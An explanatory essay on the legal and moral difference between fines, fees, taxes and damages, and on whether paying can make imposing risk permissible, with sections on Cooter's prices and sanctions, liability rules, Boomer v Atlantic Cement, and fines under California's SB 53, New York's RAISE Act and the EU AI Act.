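# Fines, fees and whether paying can buy permission to impose risk

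## The question and the terms it needs

A fine punishes an act that the rules forbid, while a fee buys permission to do something the rules allow. Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about how fundamental the difference is, because the same sum can serve as either and the person paying may not care which it is. The disagreement matters most when the act endangers other people. Governments license chemical plants and fine drunk drivers, and courts order careless surgeons to compensate their patients. Whether paying can also make it permissible to endanger someone is a separate and harder question.

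A factory owner wants to release smoke over the neighbouring town. Under one set of rules, she applies to the town council, pays $1,000 for a licence and releases the smoke. Under another, the council forbids the release, she goes ahead anyway, and an inspector who catches every violation makes her pay $1,000 the next morning. Either way she pays $1,000 and the townspeople breathe the same air. But under the licensing rules she asked and the council agreed, so a neighbour who objects disagrees mainly with the council's policy. Under the prohibition, she broke a rule that the council made to stop her. Her receipt for $1,000 records that breach, and she will break the rule again if she releases more smoke next week.

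Feldman and Teichman, in *Are All ‘Legal Dollars’ Created Equal?*, put a similar case to 420 students at two Israeli universities. The students imagined owning a fertilizer factory beside a lake and receiving an order that would require them to dump a chemical whose only effect was to raise a neighbouring factory's costs. Some read that they would need a state licence costing 100,000 shekels (about $25,000), others that the municipality was certain to detect the dumping and fine them the same amount. The students then rated how unethical it would be to produce the fertilizer on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.59 in the licence group and 6.12 in the fine group, so the students judged the same conduct differently depending on whether the payment was a licence fee or a fine. Their ratings concerned a hypothetical case and do not establish whether the conduct is in fact unethical.

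### What each payment implies about the act

| Term | Meaning | What it implies about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A payment that an authority imposes for doing what its rules forbid | The act broke the rules and stays forbidden after payment |
| Fine | A penalty that goes to a public authority | The same as any penalty |
| Price | A payment that someone must make in order to do what the rules permit | Whoever pays has done nothing wrong |
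| Fee | A price that an authority or provider charges for a permission or service | The payer may go ahead |
| Tax | A compulsory contribution to public funds | Nothing by itself; an income tax does not condemn work |
| Compensation | A payment meant to leave the person harmed or endangered no worse off | Somebody bore a loss or a danger, perhaps through no one's fault |
| Damages | Compensation that a court orders | The payer must answer for the loss, with or without having done wrong |
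| Gift | A payment that nobody was entitled to demand | Nothing |

The contrast between penalty and price comes from the legal economist Robert Cooter, whose definitions Feldman and Teichman quote (Cooter's word for a penalty is "sanction"). The definitions in the table depend on whether the rules still forbid the act after the money is paid. For example, R Street's *The moral case for fossil fuel taxes* notes that a driver who pays a speeding ticket has not acquired permission to speed. The timing of a payment is only a clue to whether it is a penalty or a price, since a diner pays for a meal after eating it and the bill is still a price. Some researchers, however, distinguish fines from fees by timing alone. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, ran a game in which players could take money from one another, and called the charge a fee if it came before the taking and a fine if it came after.

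The European Union's carbon market has both kinds of payment. A company in the scheme needs one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the amount it pays for allowances at auction or from other holders is a price. A company that comes up short faces penalties under Article 16 of the governing directive (EUR-Lex, 2024). It owes €100 for each tonne it failed to cover, an amount that rises with consumer prices. Even after paying, it must hand over the missing allowances the following year, and its government publishes its name. A shipping company that falls short in two or more consecutive periods, and does not respond to other enforcement, can be barred from ports across the Union. These measures would be very odd if the €100 were a price, because sellers do not punish customers who pay.

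A payer can treat a payment as a fee when the rules define it as a fine. In *Summer Reading*, a discussion of the philosopher Michael Sandel's book *What Money Can't Buy*, Wechsler (2012) describes parents who treated a day-care centre's fine for late pickup as a fee for extra hours. Wechsler, who writes about ethics in local government, sees the same behaviour in political committees that accept large fines as the cost of hiding where their money comes from. These committees are mistaken, because the disclosure rule binds them both before and after they pay, however easily they can afford the fine. Wechsler proposes adding penalties that are harder to budget for, such as public censure and loss of office.

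Fees and taxes are also easy to confuse, since both can go to the state and neither implies wrongdoing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974) distinguished them by what the payer receives. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to charge cable television systems 30 cents a year per subscriber, which would recover roughly the whole cost of regulating them. Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that a fee goes with a voluntary act, such as asking an agency for permission to practise medicine or run a broadcast station, and pays for a benefit that other members of society do not share. When Congress taxes, it may ignore benefits and consider only ability to pay. Part of the Commission's work protected the public at large, so the Court sent the charge back for reappraisal. Unlike a fee in this sense, a tax requires no application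 or grant, and a legislature may set it high to discourage a lawful activity.

Damages are the least settled entry in the table. A driver who carelessly injures a cyclist pays because the driving fell below a legal standard. A company that blasts rock may have to pay for every window it cracks, however careful it was. On Cooter's account, the driver pays a sanction and the company pays a price. Both payments are compensation, but that word describes only what the money is meant to do for the recipient, not whether the payer did anything wrong.

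### How a risk can wrong someone it never harms

To impose a risk on other people is to expose them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A factory whose smoke might injure a child's lungs imposes a risk on that child even if the smoke drifts away and injures nobody. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, starts from a case in which imposing a risk seems wrong even though no harm follows. Someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the man sleeps on, never finding out, so he suffers neither injury nor fright. Yet a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the shooter, a court could rightly punish the shooter afterwards, and no amount of enjoyment would justify the act. Smith takes these as signs that the shooter infringed one of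 the sleeping man's rights.

Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a "pure" risk, and they disagree about why imposing one is wrong. One answer is that the risk is itself harmful, which Maheshwari (2021) calls the Harm View in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*. Some of its defenders say that bearing a risk makes a person worse off because it frustrates a preference or sets back an interest in autonomy. Others point to the bad consequences that risks have for those who bear them, but this does little to explain cases where the person never notices the risk and nothing happens. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy, arguing that a risk narrows a person's options even if the person never notices, much as traps do when someone lays them where others might walk. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, replies that "narrowed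 options" is a metaphor, because in some of these cases the victim has exactly as many choices as before and an unwanted outcome has only become more likely.

The sleeping man's complaint doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because wronging someone is different from harming him. Rowe's *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* cites Joel Feinberg's definition, on which one person wrongs another when he violates the other's right and can neither justify nor excuse doing so. The definition doesn't require an injury. Rowe also notes David McCarthy's view that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even when no harm follows. If McCarthy is right, the factory owner could owe the townspeople compensation on the day of the release, before anyone knows whose lungs are affected.

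Not every risk wrongs somebody, though. Smith's example is a person making toast, which creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. The neighbour has no right to stop the person making toast. Smith describes two cases that challenge the obvious solution, which is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. In one, the shooter picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of death falls to one in 600,000, but pulling the trigger still seems to plainly violate the victim's rights.

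In the other case, which Smith takes from McCarthy, a man has a toxic chemical to get rid of. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful dose. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each run a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold set between those two figures would protect the neighbour but nobody on the river. Yet if the million risks are independent, the probability that at least one person comes to harm is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Smith's solution is to distinguish risk as probability from a second kind of risk that depends on what would normally happen. Whether or not that solution works, the river case gives us reason not to infer that nobody is owed anything just because each person's risk is small.

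### Discouraging, repairing and permitting

Suppose the man with the revolver leaves $1,000 on the bedside table. The money might discourage him, since he will play less often if each round costs him that much. It might repair what he did by leaving the sleeping man no worse off, although it is hard to say what needs repairing if the man is uninjured. Or it might make the act permissible, so that he did no wrong in pulling the trigger. Hardly anyone would accept that last claim about the revolver, but people often make a similar claim about smaller risks, and the rest of the subject depends on it.

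A payment can have one of these effects without the others. A fine discourages speeding without permitting it. A man who punches a stranger and then pays the hospital bill has repaired some of the damage, but the punch was still wrong. A payment can also accompany permission without repairing any harm. Feldman and Teichman observe that a pollution tax raises money for the government but does not guarantee compensation for the people the pollution harms. So evidence that a charge reduces a dangerous activity, or fully covers the resulting losses, does not show that the activity is permissible for those who pay.

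Permission here means a standing that makes an act not wrong, whereas an excuse only reduces or removes blame. If the factory's valve jams and smoke escapes despite every precaution, the owner has an excuse, but nobody gave her permission to release it. Legal and moral permission can also differ. The council's licence makes the smoke lawful, but the parents of an asthmatic child might still say that the owner wrongs them and that the council had no right to agree on their behalf.

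In the licensing case, the council's agreement permits the release, and the $1,000 is only a condition the council attached to it. If the owner had sent the council the same sum and lit her furnaces without waiting for an answer, she would have had no licence. Buying permission therefore requires someone who is entitled to grant it. The permission must also be something that its holder may sell, and the political theorist Michael Walzer has argued that societies rightly keep some things off the market.

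Artificial intelligence raises the problem on the largest scale. Leaders of AI companies have said that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and the same companies have made pledges, meaning voluntary public promises to share their wealth with the public. Some critics suspect that the pledges are a payment for the danger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of such a company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back seat, and remarks that the driver at least asks the passengers. On the definitions above, such a pledge looks most like a gift, because no authority has demanded it and nobody has granted anything in return. The critics worry that the companies, or the public, will come to treat it as a fee. It could work as a fee only if somebody entitled to accept the risk on behalf of everyone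 exposed to it had agreed.

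## What makes a payment a penalty or a price

### Cooter's two kinds of payment

The distinction between penalties and prices owes most to Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), which tried to reconcile two ways of thinking about law. Legal philosophers had usually described law as a set of commands backed by state threats, while economists had described it as a list of official prices for harming other people. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, Cooter thought that philosophers overlooked how badly officials manage an economy when they can only give orders, and that economists could not explain why some misconduct should be forbidden even to people who would happily pay for it.

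On Cooter's account, officials should use sanctions (his word for penalties) when they want people to stop doing something wrong, and prices when an activity may continue but the people doing it should take account of its costs to others. A price usually rises gradually, so a factory that emits slightly more smoke pays slightly more, whereas someone who goes even slightly over a limit faces the full sanction.

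Suppose a company drives chlorine through a town and must decide how many brake inspections to do each month. Each inspection costs $100 and lowers the expected harm to the town, which is the probability of a crash multiplied by the harm it would do. Under strict liability, the company pays for any crash it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it did fewer than three inspections a month, the number a court thinks reasonable in this example.

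| Inspections | Cost of inspections | Expected harm to the town | Company's total under strict liability | Company's total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $100 | $600 | $700 | $700 |
| 2 | $200 | $350 | $550 | $550 |
| 3 | $300 | $200 | $500 | $300 |
| 4 | $400 | $120 | $520 | $400 |
| 5 | $500 | $80 | $580 | $500 |

Three inspections minimize the combined cost to the company and the town, because each inspection costs $100, and the third prevents $150 of expected harm while the fourth would prevent only $80. Both rules lead the company to choose three, but falling short costs it far more under negligence. Dropping from three inspections to two raises its total cost from $500 to $550 under strict liability, and from $300 to $550 under negligence, because it saves $100 on the inspection but becomes liable for $350 of expected harm.

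Cooter predicted from this jump that people respond more to the size of a price than to the size of a sanction. Suppose the courts underestimate the damage and award only half of it. Under strict liability, two inspections now cost the company $375 in total and three cost $400, so it cuts back to two. Under negligence, three inspections still cost $300 and two cost $375, so it stays at three. If the courts award double the true harm, the company increases to four inspections under strict liability but stays at three under negligence. A change in the standard does affect the company under negligence. If the court starts to require four inspections, the company does four.

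The size of the jump depends on how courts calculate damages. The example assumes that a company below the standard pays for every crash, including those a third inspection would not have prevented. If courts charged it only for the additional $150 of expected harm, two inspections would cost it $350, or $50 more than three. That is the same difference as under strict liability, and the jump would disappear.

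Cooter counts strict liability as a price because a company may drive chlorine through a town as long as it pays for the damage. The company decides how many inspections to do, and it must pay for a crash even if no court finds that it drove carelessly. He counts negligence as a sanction because a court first decides what a careful company would have done and then makes the company pay only if it did less.

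Feldman and Teichman note that Cooter still treats all legal payments as interchangeable. On his account, a $100 sanction and a $100 price create the same incentive, and only the jump in cost makes people behave differently. But a jump in cost cannot define a sanction. The cost of visiting a museum jumps from nothing outside to $20 at the door without being a sanction, and a speeding fine can rise gradually with each extra mile per hour. The definition has to depend on whether the rules forbid the act.

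Cooter also offered officials a rule for choosing between sanctions and prices, based on what they can find out most easily. If they know how much care is best but cannot measure the harm in each case, they should set a standard and impose sanctions on those who fall short. If they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is worthwhile, they should charge for the harm and let people decide. For example, a council can measure the soot from each chimney without knowing what each factory's output is worth. According to Living Economics, a website that summarises Cooter's article, prices work particularly well when the cost of complying differs greatly from one person to another. With a standard, individuals don't have to do the calculation each time.

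### Condemnation

In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment is a conventional way of expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval. A prison sentence condemns the prisoner as well as confining him, and Feinberg thought that a parking ticket lacks most of that condemnation even though the driver broke a rule. Cooter took up a similar idea in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (1999). He observed that courts express anger and indignation through punishment, and argued that these expressions signal commitment and help people know what to expect of one another.

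Michael Sandel argues in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that a fine registers moral disapproval and a fee does not. He imagines a wealthy hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and regards the fine for littering as a reasonable charge for not having to carry the can out. Because the payment is a fine, Sandel thinks the hiker has still done something wrong. Wechsler, discussing the book, asks what would happen if a city officially let its police accept $1,000 for tearing up a drunk-driving ticket. The city might collect as much as it would from a $1,000 fine, and no officer would keep any of the money. Wechsler expects people to be outraged anyway, because the scheme would favour the rich and turn criminal justice into a business.

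Disapproval and prohibition do not always occur together, however. Many legislators disapprove of smoking and tax cigarettes partly for that reason, yet a smoker who pays the tax has broken no rule. When a city forbids parking on one side of a street on Tuesdays so that its sweepers can get through, the $50 paid by a driver who forgets is a penalty, even though hardly anybody thinks worse of her. Condemnation explains why some penalties hurt more than the loss of the money, but a payment can be a penalty with very little condemnation.

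Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, though he grants that it is easy to make certain penalties look just like prices. He rejects both the attempt to reduce penalties to prices and the more modest claim that the two are equivalent in practice because the essential function of both is to attach costs to actions. Fines and fees do both attach costs, but a bakery that sets its prices so high that nobody buys bread has failed as a bakery, whereas a fine that nobody ever has to pay may have worked perfectly. This difference is hard to explain if both are seen simply as costs.

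### The bad man and the profitable violation

The best-known figure associated with the opposing view is the "bad man" in "The Path of the Law", an 1897 lecture by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court. Holmes said that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a bad man would. Such a man cares about whether he will have to pay money or go to prison, not about right and wrong. Holmes asked what difference this man could see between a fine for doing something and a tax of the same amount for doing it.

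Holmes meant the bad man to help separate legal questions from moral ones, not to be a model to follow. He also observed that courts often had to decide whether a statutory charge was a penalty or a tax, and that their answer determined whether the conduct was legally wrong.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American legal scholars, turned the bad man's view into advice for companies. In a 1982 article that Feldman and Teichman quote, they wrote that the penalties Congress sets measure how much it wants firms to sacrifice to obey. They concluded that "managers not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". They excluded laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves, so the advice concerned ordinary business regulation.

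The advice makes economic sense under certain conditions. If obeying a rule would cost a company $5 million and breaking it would do $1 million of harm, the company can break the rule, pay $1 million and leave society $4 million better off. A manager who obeys out of respect for the law has wasted that $4 million. Feldman and Teichman note that the argument requires the legal price to reflect all of the harm. It also requires that violators always pay, or that the fine be high enough to make up for the times they don't. If the authorities catch one violation in ten, the fine for $1 million of harm must be $10 million. Legislatures that cap a fine at the same round number for every violation have not adjusted the cap for the harm or the chance of being caught.

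It is also unclear whether a fine measures how much Congress wants firms to sacrifice to obey a rule. Congress can tax an activity or sell permits for it when it is willing to let companies decide whether the activity is worth the cost. If it forbids the activity instead, a manager who breaks the rule and budgets for the fine is treating the ban as a tax or permit fee, which Congress could have chosen but did not. Easterbrook and Fischel could reply that Congress would have set a higher fine if it cared more, but fines may be low for other reasons, such as lobbying, inflation or an expectation that most companies will obey without much threat.

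The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more general reply to Holmes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He separated rules that guide the public from instructions that tell officials what to do when someone breaks them. A tax collector and a court clerk may have identical instructions to collect $1,000 from a factory owner. The clerk collects it because the owner broke a rule against releasing smoke, but the owner can owe the tax without breaking any such rule. The bad man studies only the instructions to officials. Hart asked why the theory of law should ignore the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if he can find out what it is. This man may release smoke with a clear conscience if he hears that it costs $1,000, but he will look for another way to run the furnaces if he hears that the council has banned it.

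Hart conceded that when inflation shrinks a fine until offenders pay it cheerfully, they may come to feel that it is only a tax. Experiments can test how often this happens. But that feeling does not make the act permissible, because the council still prohibits the smoke.

Holmes's comparison of fines to taxes holds only if the bad man considers a single payment and ignores what might follow. If he plans to do the same thing again, even he has a reason to tell the two apart, because he can carry on after paying a tax, but after paying a fine he may face a larger one, a court order to stop, or prison.

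### Which acts to forbid and which to charge for

Cooter's theory leaves open why the right amount of some activities is zero. The legal scholar Alex Raskolnikov proposed an answer in 2014, which *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System* (De Geest, 2014) summarises and extends. Raskolnikov calls some acts irredeemably inefficient because they make people worse off on balance in any form and at any level. His main example is stealing money. The thief gains only what the victim loses, so any effort that goes into the theft is a net loss. Pollution and speeding are inefficient only sometimes. A little smoke from a factory that makes medicine may be worth tolerating, and so may driving a few miles per hour faster on an empty road.

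Simply forbidding every act that is sometimes harmful would sacrifice the good cases along with the bad. De Geest therefore sorts these acts by what the legal system can find out about them:

- If courts can recognise the harmful cases, they can forbid those alone, as negligence law does with careless driving.
- If courts cannot recognise them but can measure the harm, they can charge for it and leave the decision to the person acting, who knows more about the benefits. De Geest's example is strict liability for pollution.
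- If courts can do neither, as with advertising that distorts what people want, the state has to permit the whole activity or forbid it.

De Geest's last group gives people an opportunity to profit at others' expense. A chief executive who takes $10 million from the company goes to prison if caught. If the executive instead collects $10 million through a complicated bonus formula that barely tracks performance, a court can't easily tell whether the bonus encouraged useful work, and the executive probably keeps the money. De Geest calls this camouflage. He also doubts that anyone can settle the list of irredeemable acts by reflection alone. Because the harms and benefits are often hard to measure, lawmakers' prior beliefs partly determine what they forbid, and their lists can vary between countries and over time.

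Raskolnikov and De Geest both ask whether an act makes people better off in total, but there are other reasons to forbid an act. No amount of enjoyment justifies the man with the revolver pulling the trigger, yet someone who cared only about the total would have to weigh his enjoyment against the sleeper's danger before deciding whether to ban the game or charge for it. So efficiency can give lawmakers a reason to price a risk, but the person at risk may have a claim that the total leaves out.

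### Signs of a penalty

A payment's official name can be misleading, and lawmakers don't always explain what they intended. The theory suggests several signs that a payment is a penalty, but none is conclusive.

One sign of a penalty is that the amount rises when the payer breaks the rule repeatedly or on purpose. According to the *Regulation* summary, Cooter thought that a price doesn't depend on the payer's state of mind and usually varies with the harm, while a sanction usually depends on the state of mind and need not vary with the harm. A baker doesn't charge more for a tenth loaf because the customer has already bought nine. De Geest applies this reasoning to speeding tickets, which typically rise for repeat offenders. If a ticket were just a charge for the danger, the tenth offence would cost the same as an equally dangerous first one.

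With parking, this sign can conflict with the definition. Living Economics notes that extra penalties for repeated parking violations are rare, and concludes that most judges treat parking fines as prices. Judges readily increase the penalty for repeated drunk driving. But a city that tickets a car outside a fire station still forbids parking there, and it can tow the car even after ticketing it. The judges' leniency shows only that they do not take the violation very seriously.

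Tax and insurance rules also help distinguish a penalty from a price. A company can usually deduct a licence fee from its taxable income as a cost of doing business. Section 162(f) of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code bars deductions for most payments to a government over a violation of law, with exceptions for restitution and the cost of coming into compliance. Without the bar, a company paying the 21% federal corporate tax could save $210,000 by deducting a $1 million fine, and other taxpayers would in effect bear part of the fine. Insurance would weaken the fine further, because the company would pay a steady premium and the insurer would pay the fine. Courts in many places refuse to enforce insurance against fines for deliberate wrongdoing, though the rules vary.

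Negligence does not fit this sign well. Insurers routinely cover careless driving, and a business can usually deduct the damages it pays to people its drivers injure. In these respects the law treats damages for carelessness like an ordinary cost, even though Cooter classifies them as a sanction. Because the signs can conflict, there is reason to ask what a particular payment is for.

The most direct sign that a payment is a penalty is that the authorities can still stop the act after the money is paid. An inspector who finds a factory releasing smoke can stop an owner who paid a fine yesterday, but not one who has a licence to release it. If the authorities can't stop the act, that is weaker evidence that the payment is a price, because a legislature can forbid something without giving officials a good way to prevent it. Some legal remedies even let a wrongdoer continue in exchange for money.

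### Statutory fines on AI developers

Several laws now impose fines on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on those whose models pose the greatest risks.

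| Law | Maximum fine | Enforceable from | Power to order compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | None in the penalty section |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 | None in the penalty section; the Act preserves remedies under other laws |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can order corrective measures and restrict access to a model |

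The payments in the table are penalties by definition, because each follows a breach of duty. In California, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making prohibited false statements, failing to report a safety incident, and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. The amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The section sets no higher maximum for repeat offenders. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025).

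New York punishes much the same conduct as California. Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) triples the maximum after a first violation, which is a sign of a penalty rather than a price. It also takes some account of the developer's state of mind, since a misleading statement about catastrophic risk does not count as a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

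The maximum fines would make little sense as prices for the harm. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A $1 million fine is one-thousandth of that property threshold. The fines are also not charged for the danger itself. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it, tells the truth and reports its incidents owes no penalty under these sections, even if its model remains dangerous.

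It is less clear whether a court can order a developer to comply in the two states. Neither penalty section mentions an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Another California AI law, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, allows injunctions against some companies and counts each day of a violation by an AI provider separately. SB 53's penalty section does neither. The attorneys general may still be able to seek injunctions under other laws. New York's Executive Law lets its attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. The omission therefore doesn't show that either state meant to sell permission to break the rules.

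New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of administering the Act before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file the statement or correct false information in it, and lets the office that runs the scheme recover any unpaid share. The share is a price, since a developer that pays it has done nothing wrong, and the company could ordinarily deduct it from its taxable income. But paying it does not buy permission to endanger anyone, and all the developer's other duties under the Act remain. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the section does not make the office responsible for deciding whether the model is safe enough to operate.

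The fines under the EU AI Act are most clearly penalties. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so in Europe a company can be fined for neglecting a danger as well as for failing to disclose it. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Among other powers, it can now demand documents, examine models and require a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026) or have it withdrawn (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). A company that pays a fine may therefore still have to change its model or take it off the market.

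Article 101 of the Act allows these fines when a provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently, so the payment depends on fault. A separate, higher maximum applies to AI practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* puts it at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a provider can be fined simply for withholding information or giving misleading answers.

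For a company of the size these laws target, the American fines are very small. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, for example, takes in about $185 million a day, so it would earn New York's $3 million maximum in about 23 minutes. At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the EU's maximum of 3% would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue. These comparisons use revenue, not profit, and a company could commit several violations at once.

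Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a test that would delay a new model by a month and lose the company $50 million in profit. A manager who follows Easterbrook and Fischel compares that loss with a $1 million fine and skips the test. Under both state laws, the developer would still have broken its duty to follow its framework, and paying the fine would not entitle it to skip the test next time. New York's legislature originally chose maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the state then cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original fines would have been smaller than the profit this developer kept by skipping the test.

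## How legal remedies let a wrongdoer pay and continue

A court that finds a factory's smoke unlawful can issue an injunction to stop it, or can let the factory keep operating and order the owner to pay her neighbours. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers their standard account of this choice. They separate the state's decision about who has the right, the owner to release smoke or the neighbour to breathe clean air, from its decision about how to protect that right. The state can protect it in three main ways.

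### One chimney under three rules

Suppose the law gives a factory's only neighbour the right to clean air. Burning cheap coal would save the factory's owner $100,000 a year. A valuer would put the neighbour's loss at $30,000, but the neighbour is fond of his garden and would not accept the smoke for less than $60,000.

Under a property rule, the owner needs her neighbour's agreement to burn the coal, and he can get an injunction if she burns it without his agreement. If burning it is worth $100,000 to her and he values the harm at $60,000, they might settle on $80,000, which leaves each of them $20,000 better off. Under a liability rule, she can burn the coal without asking as long as she pays a court's estimate of the damage, which is $30,000. Under an inalienability rule, the neighbour may not sell his clean air at any price, so she has to buy cleaner coal.

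| Rule | Can the neighbour stop the smoke? | Who sets the price? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Yes, unless he agrees to it | The owner and the neighbour | Both, by $20,000 each if they settle on $80,000 |
| Liability | No, provided the owner pays | A court or agency | The owner gains $70,000 and the neighbour loses $30,000 by his own reckoning |
| Inalienability | Yes, and he cannot waive the right | Nobody, because no sale is lawful | Neither |

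A liability rule therefore works as a forced sale. Governments do the same thing openly when they take a strip of farmland for a road and pay the farmer its assessed value. The farmer may object that he would have asked for more, but he has to accept the price an official sets. Forced sales can also go through when they shouldn't, because the seller loses more than the buyer gains. If the neighbour loved his garden so much that he would have accepted no less than $120,000, his loss from the smoke would exceed the owner's savings from burning coal, but she would burn it anyway because she pays only $30,000.

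Calabresi and Melamed accept this danger because bargaining often fails when many people hold the right. They imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, and the townspeople would pay $10 million, so a sale could benefit everyone. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them ask for more than $10,000, there will be no park. A factory that needed the consent of 10,000 neighbours would face the same problem.

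People can't bargain over accidents in advance because they don't know whom they might injure. Under a property rule, a driver would have to find everyone on her route and buy what Calabresi and Melamed call "the right to knock off an arm or a leg". Strictly enforcing this rule would end most driving. The philosopher Robert Nozick later built part of his theory of risk on the same difficulty.

The law can also give the right to the factory, so that the neighbour has to pay for clean air, either at whatever price the owner accepts or at a price that officials set. Calabresi and Melamed thought that lawyers had overlooked the second arrangement. *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights* (Coleman and Kraus, 1986) discusses a 1972 case in which an Arizona court used it. The court stopped a cattle feedlot from operating but made the property developer who had sued pay for it to move or close, so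 the payment was for ending the nuisance rather than continuing it.

Calabresi and Melamed think a complete ban on selling the right to clean air is unrealistic, but they can see a case for inalienable limits on how much pollution people may agree to. Without them, people who can withstand today's smoke might sell that right and leave later generations with irreversible damage.

### A penalty for not asking

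Calabresi and Melamed report that beginning law students like to ask why a thief should not just pay for what he took. Part of the answer is that many thieves escape. But Calabresi and Melamed think the law should make a thief pay more than the value of the goods even if the police caught every thief.

Suppose the neighbour has a property right to be free of the smoke, but the owner burns the coal without asking him, then pays $30,000 in damages when he sues. If she owes nothing more, she has turned the property rule into a liability rule on her own authority, and his power to refuse had no effect. Calabresi and Melamed would therefore add an "undefinable kicker" to the damages, in the form of a criminal penalty, to deter people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them. They do not calculate its size, but if the neighbour would have consented for $80,000, a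 penalty below $50,000 would still make it cheaper for the owner to burn the coal without asking and pay afterwards.

This also explains why they would punish a thief but not an ordinary driver who has an accident. The thief knows what he will take and from whom, so he could have offered to buy it, an opportunity the driver doesn't have.

Coleman and Kraus object that an injunction already prevents an owner who obeys it from taking first and paying later. For example, a neighbour who sees a factory chimney going up can ask a judge to forbid the smoke. On their view, the argument for a kicker holds only against strangers, since nobody can get an injunction against an unknown burglar. This objection narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it, because most thieves are strangers and a factory can release a good deal of smoke before a judge hears the case.

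The kicker resembles what Cooter calls a sanction, but Calabresi and Melamed justify it as a way to get people to bargain when they can, not by saying that theft is wrong in itself. They prefer bargaining because a court can only guess what the owner would have accepted.

### Cement dust in New York

*Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York, is a clear example of a court replacing a property rule with a liability rule. A large cement plant near Albany was sending dirt, smoke and vibration onto its neighbours' land. The trial judge found this to be a nuisance, an unlawful interference with someone's enjoyment of land, and put the permanent damage to all the plaintiffs' properties at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant, about 240 times as much, and employed over 300 people there.

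Under existing New York law, the neighbours should have got an injunction. In an earlier case, a pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million polluted a stream running past a farm. The farmer was losing only about $100 a year, but the same court stopped the mill, saying that a large difference between the two sides' losses was no reason to refuse an injunction.

In 1970 none of the judges wanted to close the cement plant at once. Judge Francis Bergan, writing for the majority, considered giving the company 18 months to control its dust, but he thought a solution depended on research by the whole cement industry. He also noted that a looming shutdown would pressure the company to settle. So the court granted an injunction that would lift as soon as the company paid permanent damages. Payment would create a "servitude", a burden that stays with the land, so later buyers of the properties could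 not sue over the dust either.

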